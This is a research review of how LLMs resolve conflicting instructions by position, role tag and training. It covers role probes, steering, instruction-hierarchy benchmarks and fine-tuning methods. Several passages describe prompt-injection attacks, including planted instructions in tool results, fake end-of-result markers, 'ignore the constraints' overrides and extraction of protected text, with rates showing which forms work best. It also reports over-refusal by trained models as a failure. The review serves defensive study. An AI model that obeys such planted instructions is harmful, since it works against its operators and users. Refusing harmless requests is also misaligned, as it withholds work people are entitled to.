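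Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, traced part of position bias to the causal mask. They gave Mistral 7B the key-value task with 50 pairs and changed the mask in layers 2 to 8 so that the tokens of the needed pair could not draw on any earlier text, as though the pair came first. Attention to the pair then increased in layers 15 to 20, and accuracy improved wherever the pair stood. The researchers had not changed the pair's rotary encoding or the mask in those later layers, so the early layers must have left information about position in the hidden states, which the later layers used.

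Researchers looked for a channel, one of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state, that rises or falls steadily from the beginning of a text to the end. Rescaling one such channel raised average accuracy by up to 15.2 points on lists of keys and values and up to 9.3 points on questions with 20 passages. In Vicuna, amplifying the channel shifted attention towards the beginning of the text, and reversing its sign shifted it towards the end. This is good evidence that the channel helps cause position bias.

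The method reduced the bias but also shifted it. On the key-value lists, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 24.6% to 38.0% when the pair was a quarter of the way through the list, but fell from 77.6% to 63.6% when it was at the start. Llama 2 13B's average accuracy fell from 71.0% to 53.9%. Yu and colleagues note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 are nearly perfect at this kind of retrieval, which leaves little to correct.

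Both groups tested whether a model finds a fact. Rescaling the same channel while a model answers the *WhoWins* conflicts would show whether this signal also affects which instruction the model follows. If it does, amplifying the signal should make the model follow the first line more often.

### When closeness to the question doesn't help

When statements conflict, a model can respond in a way that neither primacy nor recency predicts. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. The model can answer from the prompt or from what it learned in training.

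In one test, researchers added 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells. When this text stood between the false statement and the question, Pythia 2.8B, an older model without chat training, preferred the false answer in 92.5% of cases. When the false statement came directly before the question, the figure was 40.7%. If models favored whatever they had read last, the second figure should have been higher than the first.

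The kind of filler also mattered. When the filler consisted of true statements about other capitals, the false statement usually had the least effect in the middle. With 512 tokens of this filler, Pythia 1.4B preferred the false answer in 7.8% of cases when the false statement was in the middle and 29.6% when it came first.

Fouilhé and colleagues varied the position of the statement only in Pythia models, and the effect of filler did not hold across all models. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, adding the plant-cell text before the question made the false answer much less common. The prompts also set a statement against the model's memory rather than one instruction against another. Still, the result is a reason for caution about explanations based on distance alone. Moving a line also changes what is next to it, and in *WhoWins* the position of the task strongly affected whether models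 followed the later line.

### Measuring which role a model perceives

None of this explains why a system tag has so little effect on some models. A model might recognize that a passage comes from a tool and obey it anyway, or it might not represent the passage as a tool result at all. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built role probes to find out which happens. A role probe is a simple classifier that takes a token's hidden state and gives the probability that the token belongs to each role.

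The researchers trained the probe on 250 passages of ordinary web text, with an identical copy of each passage inside each of five tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). They added filler to keep positions comparable. Only the tags differed, so the probe had to learn how a tag changes the hidden states of the words inside it. The probe was a linear classifier, which can only add up the numbers in a hidden state with fixed weights. Training it on ordinary chats would not work, because user messages sound different from tool results, and it could learn the style without learning anything about tags.

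The researchers then tested the probe on real conversations, which were not in its training data. In a chat with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes, the probe gave the model's written reasoning an average probability of 85% for the reasoning role, and the user's messages 74% for the user role. When the researchers removed all the tags, the figures hardly changed, at about 82% and 75%. Even when the whole conversation was inside user tags, the probe gave the reasoning 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role.

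They repeated the test with 200 conversations on four models, this time putting everything inside tool tags. The table shows the average probabilities for text that users had written.

| Model | User role, correct tags | User role, tool tags | Tool role, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
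| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong tag raised the tool probability by 6 to 15 points in every model, but style had a much larger effect. Ye and colleagues also tested attacks and found that planted text succeeded more often when the probe placed it in a more trusted role.

A real role tag sometimes seems to affect a model differently from text that only imitates the role. In *WhoWins*, adding a developer tag to a late operator policy made gpt-oss follow that policy over conflicting instructions far more often, though the wording stayed the same. Ye and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that sounding like a role is indistinguishable, to the model, from having that role. The probe measures one set of directions in the hidden states, and the difference between a real tag and an imitation could lie in others.

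### Position as a sign of the system role

The probe's probability for the system role depended on position, much as its probabilities for the other roles depended on style. Ye and colleagues took the same kind of conversations, removed the tags, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's usual system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100. The probe gave untagged text at the very beginning a probability of nearly 100% for the system role, and that probability fell almost steadily through the text that followed. The real system prompt got about 5%, similar to the untagged text just before it. When the system prompt was in its normal place at the start, the probability also dropped quickly as the text went on.

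The model itself must have learned to associate early text with the system role, since position had no connection with role in the probe's training. It probably learned this because system messages nearly always come first. Fine-tuning can teach a model the same kind of shortcut.

This might help explain why a policy has less effect when it is deep inside a long operator prompt. But on gpt-oss, the operator's policy normally goes in a developer message, and the probes had no developer category. The strong effect of a late developer tag in *WhoWins* suggests the model may treat that role differently. Ye and colleagues ran the position test only on gpt-oss-20b, and the study's four models had about 20 to 120 billion parameters.

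Ye and colleagues also tested the probes on 160 of the system–user conflicts from Geng and colleagues. They measured how system-like and how user-like the text appeared to gpt-oss-20b before it replied, and used the ratio to predict whether the user's constraint would win. The prediction had an AUC of 0.74, meaning that given one conflict the user won and one the user didn't, it ranks them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions from the number of tokens scored 0.59, and those from the overall size of the activations, the numbers inside the model, scored 0.60. Perceived role therefore helps predict who will win, but it leaves much of the outcome unexplained.

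### How a model represents the conflict

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, expanded the conflicts from Geng and colleagues to 120,000 prompts and ran them on Llama 3.1 8B. A linear classifier predicted from the hidden state at the end of the prompt whether the reply would follow the higher-ranking constraint, the lower-ranking one or neither. It reached an AUC above 0.89 for every kind of conflict, and most of the improvement across layers came by about layer 10 of 32.

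The classifier relied on different directions for system–user conflicts than for the three kinds of social conflict, such as CEO against intern, so Llama does not seem to use one general signal of authority for all four kinds of conflict. But both constraints in the social conflicts were in the user message, so the layout could explain part of the difference.

Zeng also estimated how much the words of each constraint raised or lowered the score of the first token in the reply. In 25.6% of system–user conflicts, one constraint raised the score and the other lowered it, compared with 16.4% of conflicts between a majority and a minority. Zeng interprets this as the model detecting the system–user conflict more often but then failing to resolve it in the system's favor. The measure is a rough guide to detection, because two constraints can have opposite effects on a token's score without the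 model representing them as a conflict. When the constraints disagree about word count, the first token may also be the same whichever one the model follows.

It is easier to predict which instruction a model will follow than to explain why. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states to predict which of two conflicting instructions it would follow, with 97% accuracy. That figure gives both outcomes equal weight, although the model followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. They point out that some success is inevitable, because a model that is about to write JSON must differ internally from one that is about to write prose. A classifier given only the pair of constraints, their wording and which one was in the system message reached 80%, so the hidden states contain information beyond these features of the prompt. Accuracy was 95% on Qwen2.5 7B and 93% on gpt-oss-20b,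 with similar margins over that baseline.

To test whether this signal affects the decision, they added a direction from their classifiers to Llama's hidden states while it wrote, a technique called steering. They used four pairs of constraints, such as bulleted or numbered lists and past or present tense, and left out broken or repetitive replies. Averaging the directions from the four separate classifiers worked best, raising the share of replies that followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%, so a signal that predicts which instruction the model follows does not necessarily affect that choice much.

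Each instruction in a pair took a turn in the system message. For the list and greeting pairs, steering made the model follow the system message most of the time in both arrangements. For tense and for JSON against plain text, it worked in one arrangement and almost never in the other. A direction that simply represented "obey the system message" should have worked in both, so for those pairs the steering may have favored one tense or format over the other.

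Zeng's attempt at steering has a similar problem. Zeng added the difference between majority conflicts and system–user conflicts to Llama's hidden states, but this did not make Llama obey the system message. Zeng concludes that it strengthened instruction-following regardless of role. In the word-count example, one instruction was to write fewer than five words and the other was to write more than 30. Strong steering shortened the reply whichever instruction was in the system message. That would also happen if the added direction just made replies shorter, and a random direction also shortened them in one of the two arrangements.

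## Are the effects the same in every model?

Some effects of position and role have the same direction in every model that researchers tested, but their size varies widely, and models don't all rank sources in the same order. An effect has the same direction if a change, such as moving an instruction later, makes every model more likely to follow that instruction. It has a similar size if a figure measured on one model roughly holds for another. The ranking is the same if, for example, every model follows the operator over the user and the user over a tool result.

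The advantage of the first line within a single message varies much less across models than other effects do, in both direction and size. It appeared in all 26 *WhoWins* configurations, at 72% to 95%.

### Three model families

In the Ladder trials by Laddha and colleagues, when neither line came from the operator, the later line won 69% to 89% of the time on Qwen 3, 60% to 81% on Qwen 3.5 and 51% to 58% on gpt-oss. The later line had an advantage in all three model families, but the size of that advantage varied. On gpt-oss-120b, the later line won 51.37% of the time, close to an even split.

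In conflicts that involved the operator, the operator's policy always appeared first. Qwen 3 followed it in 6% to 17% of these conflicts and Qwen 3.5 in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models followed it in 63% and 76%.

The low rates on Qwen could just reflect a tendency to follow later text. To check this, we can compare the operator's win rate with the first line's win rate when neither line came from the operator.

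| Model | First line wins, neither from the operator | Operator's line wins, sent first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, thinking off | 20.99% | 8.86% | −12.13 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 10.95% | 6.07% | −4.88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 25.16% | 11.66% | −13.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking off | 38.36% | 41.50% | +3.14 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, thinking on | 32.58% | 36.76% | +4.18 |
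| gpt-oss-20b | 42.14% | 62.94% | +20.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.63% | 75.73% | +27.10 |

On every Qwen 3 configuration, the operator's line did worse than an early line from another source. The results for Qwen 3.5 were mixed, and on gpt-oss the operator's line did clearly better. The comparison isn't exact, because the operator's line always came before the task, while the other lines sometimes came after it. Still, the difference on gpt-oss was more than 20 points, which is hard to attribute to position alone.

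Models more consistently favored the user over the tool result. The user's line beat the tool result 52.57% of the time on Qwen3-14B without thinking, 78.51% on Qwen3.5-2B with thinking and 77.16% on gpt-oss-20b. This preference appeared in all three families, although it was very weak in some models.

The forecasts of larger conflicts also suggest that the source matters more in some model families than in others. Laddha and colleagues started with a forecast based on the order of the lines, then added one number per source for how strongly the model favored that source. This improved the forecast on both gpt-oss models and in 10 of the 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but in only 3 of the 10 Qwen 3 configurations. Order alone recovered 50% to 62% of the gap between an even guess and the reference forecast on Qwen 3, compared with about 1% and 27% on the two gpt-oss models.

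The difference between families also depends on which replies are counted. Over all usable replies, gpt-oss-20b followed the operator 34.57% of the time, no more often than some Qwen 3.5 models. The larger gpt-oss-120b still followed the operator in 51.03% of usable replies, compared with about 30% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in either thinking mode.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the instruction hierarchy, which may explain the difference. But the chat templates also differ, and Qwen 3 ran on an older version of the serving software, with a different number format for its calculations. Comparing gpt-oss-120b with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B avoids some of these problems, since the two are similar in total size and ran on the same software version. Their training and chat templates still differ, so this comparison can't identify the cause either. Identifying it would require two copies of one model that differ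 only in whether they were trained on the instruction hierarchy.

### Size and thinking mode

Larger models are not consistently less sensitive to order. The table shows how often models followed the later line in conflicts between the user, the tool result and the saved note.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 79.01% | 69.36% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.22% | 76.11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.44% | 82.06% |
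| Qwen3-8B | 83.86% | 85.10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.05% | 81.46% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 63.26% | 62.35% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 66.04% | 59.77% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72.79% | 70.64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.52% | 74.84% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 61.64% | 61.79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 73.82% | 72.58% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 67.03% | 67.42% |

With thinking turned off, the largest Qwen 3 model favored the later line most. In Qwen 3.5, the preference grew with model size up to 9 billion parameters, but the 27-billion-parameter model had the weakest preference of all. Total size is also an imperfect measure, because the two largest Qwen 3.5 models use only about 3 billion and 10 billion of their parameters for each token.

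The role tag's effect was more clearly related to model size in Qwen 3. In tool and file-write tasks without thinking, giving an opening policy a system tag instead of a label lowered its score by 48.75 points on the smallest model and 16.79 on the largest. Qwen 3.5 did not follow this trend, with a drop of 19.81 points on the smallest model and 29.43 on the largest.

Thinking usually weakened the preference for later text. The later line's win rate fell in 9 of the 12 Qwen models, by up to 9.65 points, and rose by at most 1.24 points in the other three.

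When an operator's policy came first, thinking raised its win rate at four of the five Qwen 3 sizes, by up to 12.94 points, but lowered it at five of the seven Qwen 3.5 sizes, by up to 12.78 points. The Qwen 3.5 result is less certain, since only two of the five declines held in both halves of the scenarios. Sampling settings also differed between the thinking and non-thinking modes.

In the tests of numbered priorities, thinking helped most of the Qwen models, but those prompts stated which instruction to follow. When no rule is stated, more reasoning may just give the model more chances to decide that the later instruction is a correction.

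### Moving examples and formatting instructions

Size had a similarly uneven effect in a study of worked examples. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tested ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Cohere families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They put the same block of five examples at the start or end of either the system message or the user message. Only placement at the end of the user message put the examples after the question.

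On MMLU, an academic multiple-choice benchmark, putting the examples after the question lowered average accuracy by 18 to 21 points compared with each of the three places before it. Those three places differed from one another by less than 3 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Accuracy on MMLU therefore depended mainly on whether the examples came before or after the question, although Cobbina and Zhou describe their results as a preference for the beginning of the prompt. Moving the examples from the end of the system message to the start of the user message, which changed their role tag but hardly changed their position, made almost no difference on average.

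Larger models generally changed fewer of their answers when the examples in the prompt moved. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the start of the user message to the start of the system message changed over 20% of Llama 3 3B's answers but under 10% of Llama 3 70B's. Cobbina and Zhou call the trend with size weak, and it didn't hold for arithmetic problems, where nearly all of the models changed more than 90% of their answers.

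The effect of position also reversed within one model family. Moving the examples from the start of the system message to the end of the user message lowered the share of improved arithmetic answers from 42.0% to 11% on Llama 3 3B, but raised it from 21.5% to 88% on Llama 3 70B. Across all the tasks, Qwen 1.5B did best with examples in the system message, and Llama 3 70B did best with examples at the start of the user message. A developer who moves to a larger model may therefore need to test the prompt layout again, even within the same family. None of these tasks contained conflicting instructions, so the results don't show whether size affects which instruction a model follows.

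A formatting instruction can also have different effects in different models. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user disagrees. In their multiple-choice test, the model answered a question and the user then argued for a wrong option. An instruction to reply with only a letter appeared either with the question or with the user's objection.

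On 36 questions that both models had answered correctly, moving the instruction from the objection to the question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in by 19.0 points and lowered it for Qwen3-4B by 7.8 points. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0059). The drop for Qwen3-4B was not significant on its own (p = 0.10), although a rerun without the compression used in the first test found a larger drop of 11.1 points (p = 0.0455).

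The instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two places. Gupta and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the result, because a difference in wording should affect both models in the same direction. That argument is weak, since two models can react differently to the same words. Their free-form test is cleaner because it moved an identical sentence. The move reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B gave in by 5.1 points and made practically no difference to Qwen3-4B, which is good evidence that the size of the effect varies between models. But this test left out Qwen2.5-3B, so the evidence for the reversal still comes only from the version with different wording.

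Reply length is more direct evidence of instruction following. Llama 3.1 8B's median reply to the objection was one character when the letter-only instruction came with the objection, and 284 characters when the instruction had come with the original question. Qwen3-4B's median was one character in both cases, so it usually kept following the instruction from the previous turn, while Llama usually did not. A user who asserts a wrong answer isn't giving a conflicting instruction, but a difference like this could affect how long an operator's formatting rule lasts in a conversation.

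### What is known about closed models

*IH-Benchmark* is the broadest comparison that includes closed models. It measures how well models obey roles but doesn't vary position. Its first version, from July 2026, covered 37 model configurations, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. A revised version covers 32, with five runs of each, and groups and weights the tests differently. The figures below come from the revised version unless noted otherwise.

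The benchmark has 499 conflicts between the system message and the user, and 1,824 between the user and a tool result. In one conflict, the system message forbids the word "example" and the user asks for a couple of examples. In another, a user asks a coding agent to analyze a repository whose description contains an instruction to save a false memory. The model passes if it doesn't follow the lower-ranking instruction. In the tool conflicts, it can pass without finishing the task if it stops and warns the user. Programs score most replies, and a language model judges some of the others.

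The overall score, which averages the scores for the two kinds of conflict, ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning. Average pass rates were above 96% when nothing conflicted, so most failures under conflict did not come from an inability to do the tasks.

| Model | Followed system over user | Resisted instructions in tool results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% |
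| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 92.3% | 77.7% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | 71.7% | 53.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

Claude and GPT models took the top six places, but not all closed models scored well. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning enabled, scored higher overall than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2, while Amazon's closed Nova 2 Lite was near the bottom. Every GPT configuration was better at following the system message over the user than at resisting instructions in tool results, while the reverse was true for four of the six Claude models.

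Larger models scored higher within some families. With medium reasoning, GPT-5 Mini scored 88.2% overall, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano scored 68.0%. But Qwen 3 235B came last, behind an 80-billion-parameter model from the same developer.

More reasoning had a more consistent effect. All seven models tested at two or more reasoning settings scored higher overall with more reasoning, by 1.1 to 16.4 points. Scores on particular tasks can still fall. In the July version, reasoning raised Grok 4.20's overall score but lowered its pass rate from 100.0% to 50.0% as a health-support agent and from 58.3% to 27.1% as a coding agent.

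A model can score low on tool results without ranking tools above users. Many of the planted instructions asked for an addition, such as an emoji or a disclaimer, so a model that followed them could fail while still doing the user's task. In *WhoWins*, where the reply could follow only one instruction, smaller Qwen 3 models usually favored the user over the tool result. The tool result also came after the user's request in every *IH-Benchmark* conflict, whereas *WhoWins* balanced the order.

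The fixed order also limits what the high scores can show. The instruction that should win came first in both kinds of conflict, so a score near 100% rules out a strong bias toward the later instruction, but a bias toward the earlier one could also produce it.

The effect of warnings in the system message also varied widely between models. A detailed warning about instructions in tool results raised the pass rate of Grok 4.20 with reasoning from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B's stayed at about 5%. The average over all configurations rose from 63.4% to 76.2%, which isn't representative of either model.

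The July version includes one test of how formatting affects conflicts in recent closed models. The planted instruction either appeared plainly at the end of a tool result or followed characters that made the tool result look as if it had ended. Outside the agent simulations, GPT-5.4 failed 6 of 312 conflicts with the plain version and 22 of 312 with the imitation ending. Claude Opus 4.6 failed once with the plain version and never with the imitation. The average pass rate for all 37 configurations was 72.0% with the plain version and 63.4% with the imitation.

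A third version kept the imitation ending and also told the model to pause its current task. It was the hardest version for Nova 2 Lite, which passed 12.5% of the time, and the easiest for GPT-5.4, which passed 99.0%. So the most effective version for an attacker differed even between these two closed models.

None of these four studies varied the order of conflicting instructions on a recent Claude, GPT or Gemini model. *WhoWins* and the study of worked examples include only open-weight models, and the study of sycophancy used three small open models. *IH-Benchmark* includes no Gemini models, and its newest Claude and GPT models are Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. McMillan put a rule at different positions in a file on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no detectable effect, but nothing in that test contradicted the rule. A developer using a closed model therefore can't assume that the preference for later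 messages is as strong as on Qwen 3 or as weak as on gpt-oss.

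## Can training make models follow the source instead of the position?

Training makes models follow the higher-ranking instruction much more often, even in kinds of conflict absent from the training data. It is less certain that they learn to identify that instruction by its source. In typical training examples, the higher-ranking instruction also comes first, so a model could do well just by favoring the start of the text. At least one fine-tuned model learned something close to that. None of the studies described here shows that its method removes order effects in long contexts.

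### Examples that agree and examples that conflict

Wallace and colleagues established the approach to this training in 2024. They needed examples of both conflicting and compatible instructions, because a model trained only on conflicts might stop following users' instructions altogether.

The training examples with instructions that agree began as requests with several parts, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish. A language model split each request into separate instructions, which were then spread over messages of different ranks. The model being trained had to produce the reply it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

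When instructions conflicted, the training target was the reply the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. Suppose the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text includes an instruction to greet the reader. The right reply lists the verbs, including those in the planted instruction. To produce such replies, the researchers gave a model an extra system instruction to treat everything in the text as data, and discarded any example where it followed the planted instruction anyway. They then trained on the remaining replies without the extra system instruction. When the model had no sensible way to continue, the target was a refusal.

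They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a copy that had only general training. The hierarchy data improved resistance to conflicting instructions by up to 63%. It also helped by up to 34% in tests they had deliberately kept out of the training data, such as instructions in results from tools other than a web browser. Stating the ranking in a system message helped much less than training did.

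A model can score perfectly on tests of conflicting instructions by refusing everything, so the researchers also tested whether it refused harmless requests. The trained model followed compatible instructions nearly as well as the comparison model on most tests. It did worse on two sets of harmless requests that resembled attacks, including ordinary questions about the system message. The training also treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as a conflict, so it included no examples where the model should follow one.

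### Rewards that a program can check

Later work relied more on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. They define the hierarchy as a way of narrowing down the acceptable replies. At first every reply is acceptable. The following rule then applies to each role in turn, from system to tool:

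> If any acceptable replies also satisfy this role's instructions, keep only those. Otherwise, leave the set as it is.

If the system message requires snake_case and the user wants short field names, both instructions narrow the set of acceptable replies. If the user wants camelCase, no reply satisfies both, so the user's instruction has no effect. Taken literally, the rule would also drop a harmless request in the same user message, such as one to alphabetize the fields. Guo and colleagues say elsewhere that a model should ignore only the conflicting instructions.

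Each training task has a high-ranking instruction, a blank for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the reply. The instructions are easy to follow, such as including the word "kiwi", so a low reward usually means the model ranked the instructions wrongly. During training, a second language model fills in the blank. It tries conflicting messages on the current version of the model being trained and revises them based on the results, so the conflicts get harder as the model improves.

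One of the four groups of tasks targets over-refusal, using harmless requests that look like forbidden ones. For example, the system message might give a password and say that it isn't confidential, so refusing to repeat it counts as a failure. The researchers also trained a version of the model without this group.

| Average score | With over-refusal tasks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Following the higher-ranking instruction | 94.1% | 95.7% |
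| Avoiding unnecessary refusals | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Helpfulness in safety tests | 77.3% | 61.3% |

Judged only on conflicts, the version that refused too much would have looked better.

Before training, GPT-5-Mini averaged 84.1% on the first of these measures, which covers 16 benchmarks. Some of them resemble the training tasks, but the model also improved on conversations from a different source. Its score there rose from 84% to 95% for system-user conflicts and from 83% to 95% for developer-user conflicts, but stayed at 86% for system-developer conflicts. Results on science and math tests hardly changed, but the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 in chat comparisons fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

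Guo and colleagues also tested several safeguards, one of which repeats the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking one. Repetition made the original GPT-5-Mini more reliable with only a slight loss of capability. After training, the safeguards generally improved reliability only a little and with a larger loss of capability, and some reduced both reliability and capability. The small gains could mean that the trained model depended less on which instruction came last, but the model was also already resolving most conflicts correctly, so there was little left to improve.

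### Training a model to reason about rank

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models to think about how the instructions relate before replying. They started with 7,192 tasks in which the system message sets a checkable constraint and the user makes a compatible request. Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote half of the requests to contradict the constraint. In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the rewritten request asks for no special formatting. The same program can check the replies to both versions for highlights.

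The table shows scores on the conflicts in *IHEval*. All the models wrote out their reasoning. For the middle column and the trained models, the prompt also included an instruction to compare the two messages and give priority to the system message.

| Model | Before training | With the ranking in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
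| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |

Training raised the smaller models' scores by 17 to 23 points over the prompt alone. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer and larger model, the prompt produced nearly all of the improvement and training added only 1.5 points. This kind of training may therefore matter less for models that already respond well to a stated ranking.

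Part of the improvement came from following instructions better in general. Training Qwen3-8B only on compatible instructions still raised its conflict score by 7.5 points, to 54.0%, compared with a gain of 17 points from the full training. Random rewards brought no improvement. Training the model to copy worked answers from gpt-oss-120b raised the conflict score to 65.3%, slightly above reinforcement learning, but lowered accuracy on MMLU from about 81% to 68%.

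In the multi-turn part of *IHEval*, later user messages contradict the system message. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 40.6% with the prompt to 84.5% after training, although the training data contained only single-turn conflicts. The later messages therefore lost much of their advantage in short conversations. But a model that simply favored the beginning of the conversation would also do well on these conflicts.

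### Making content uninformative

A model might also learn that certain kinds of instruction usually take priority. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, made this pattern harder to learn by assigning instructions to ranks at random. Their 43,380 examples include 30,594 with a conflict and 12,786 without one.

A solver, a program that searches for the best combination under fixed rules, worked out which instructions the model should follow. It may not keep two instructions that contradict each other, and it maximizes the total weight of those it keeps:

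> weight of an instruction = B^(K − level)

The level is 0 for system, 1 for user and 2 for tool results and other material. Suppose B is 10 and K is 2, which gives weights of 100, 10 and 1. Suppose also that the system message requires JSON, and the user wants plain text and a short reply. Keeping JSON and the short reply scores 110, while keeping plain text and the short reply scores 20. The solver therefore drops only the request for plain text. B has to be large enough that many low-ranking instructions can't outweigh a high-ranking one. If B is 10, eleven user instructions would outweigh one system instruction.

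For each example, the researchers trained the model to prefer a reply that respected the ranking over one that did not. The results were uneven. On Qwen3 4B, the score for identifying a text's language despite a conflicting instruction rose from 4.5 to 70.7, but the score for extracting verbs rose only from 0.1 to 0.8. Scores on the two kinds of security conflict fell, from 25.6 to 20.3 and from 13.1 to 9.8. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score for language identification rose from 0.6 to 15.2 when the instructions conflicted, but fell from 95.4 to 47.9 when they were compatible.

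Training Llama to copy the correct replies did even more damage, lowering its score on single-turn formatting rules from 79.6 to 27.0 even when nothing conflicted with them. Yang and colleagues didn't study conflicts between instructions of equal rank, so their results don't show whether training changes which of two conflicting user instructions a model follows.

Chen and colleagues controlled the content more strictly by pairing text-processing tasks that can each be applied to the message containing the other. Their 99 tasks make 99 × 98 = 9,702 ordered pairs, of which they kept 9,544. Every pair appears twice, once with each task in the system message. The correct response always follows the task in the system message, so a task's content gives no clue about whether to follow it.

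They scored the trained models on four existing benchmarks:

> conflict resistance = score with a conflict ÷ score without one

Conflict resistance rose by an average of 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B. The training data consisted of English system and user messages, but the benchmarks also included tool results and covered six languages. Average scores without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 points for Gemma. Some conflict resistance scores exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better on a task with a conflicting instruction than without one. The researchers treat this as over-defense and suggest adding examples without conflicts.

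However, in a standard prompt with one system message and one user message, the system message still comes first after the roles are reversed. A model that learned to follow the first message would therefore still pick the right task in every pair.

### Did the model learn the role or a shortcut?

Suppose that, in the training data, the instruction to extract verbs always comes from the system and the instruction to translate always comes from the user. At least three rules would then fit the data equally well and differ only on prompts that the data doesn't contain.

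| Prompt | If the model goes by role | If it goes by type of task | If it goes by closeness to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: extract the verbs. User: translate. | Extracts | Extracts | Extracts |
| System: translate. User: extract the verbs. | Translates | Extracts | Translates |
| System: general advice, then extract the verbs. User: translate. | Extracts | Extracts | Could do either |

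In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind, first on a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned on data modeled on that of Wallace and colleagues. In each of 50 prompts, the system message gave the model a job, such as answering general questions about money, and told it to refuse certain requests. The user then made one of those requests. The researchers added a sentence, either in the user message or at the end of the system message, telling the model to ignore the constraints. They sampled ten replies to each prompt.

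The operator can cancel its own rule, but users can't, so a model that follows the source should refuse when the sentence is in the user message and be much more willing to comply when it is in the system message.

| Model | Refusals, override in user message | Refusals, override in system message |
|---|---|---|
| Before hierarchy training | 100% | 74% |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

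The trained model refused overrides almost every time, regardless of who issued them. It would have scored nearly full marks on a benchmark that puts overrides only in user messages, which wouldn't show that it also refuses overrides from other sources.

The test doesn't show what the model learned instead. It may have learned to distrust sentences that sound like overrides, or just to refuse more. The original model didn't follow the source well either, since it still refused 74% of the time when the operator had lifted the rule. Moving the sentence changed its position as well as its role.

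### From task type to closeness to the start

For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on harmless examples only, so that it couldn't learn to recognize attacks. The roughly 2,300 examples used 50 system tasks, with user text that could be read as either material for the task or a separate instruction. In one example, the system task is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical".

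The researchers then tested the model on attacks in which a user tries to obtain protected text or get past an access check. After the first round of training, it resisted 86% to 90% of attacks in two test sets but only 33% in the other two. In one failure, the user asked for a grammar check, which resembled the system tasks in the training data. To see if the type of task was misleading the model, the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. The replies stayed largely the same, so the model was relying on the type of task more than on the role.

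The remedy was to add swapped examples to the training data. The table shows how often the model resisted the attacks.

| Test set | Before training | First training set | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected text, set 1 | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Protected text, set 2 | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Protected text, set 3 | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Access check | 4% | 33% | 72% |

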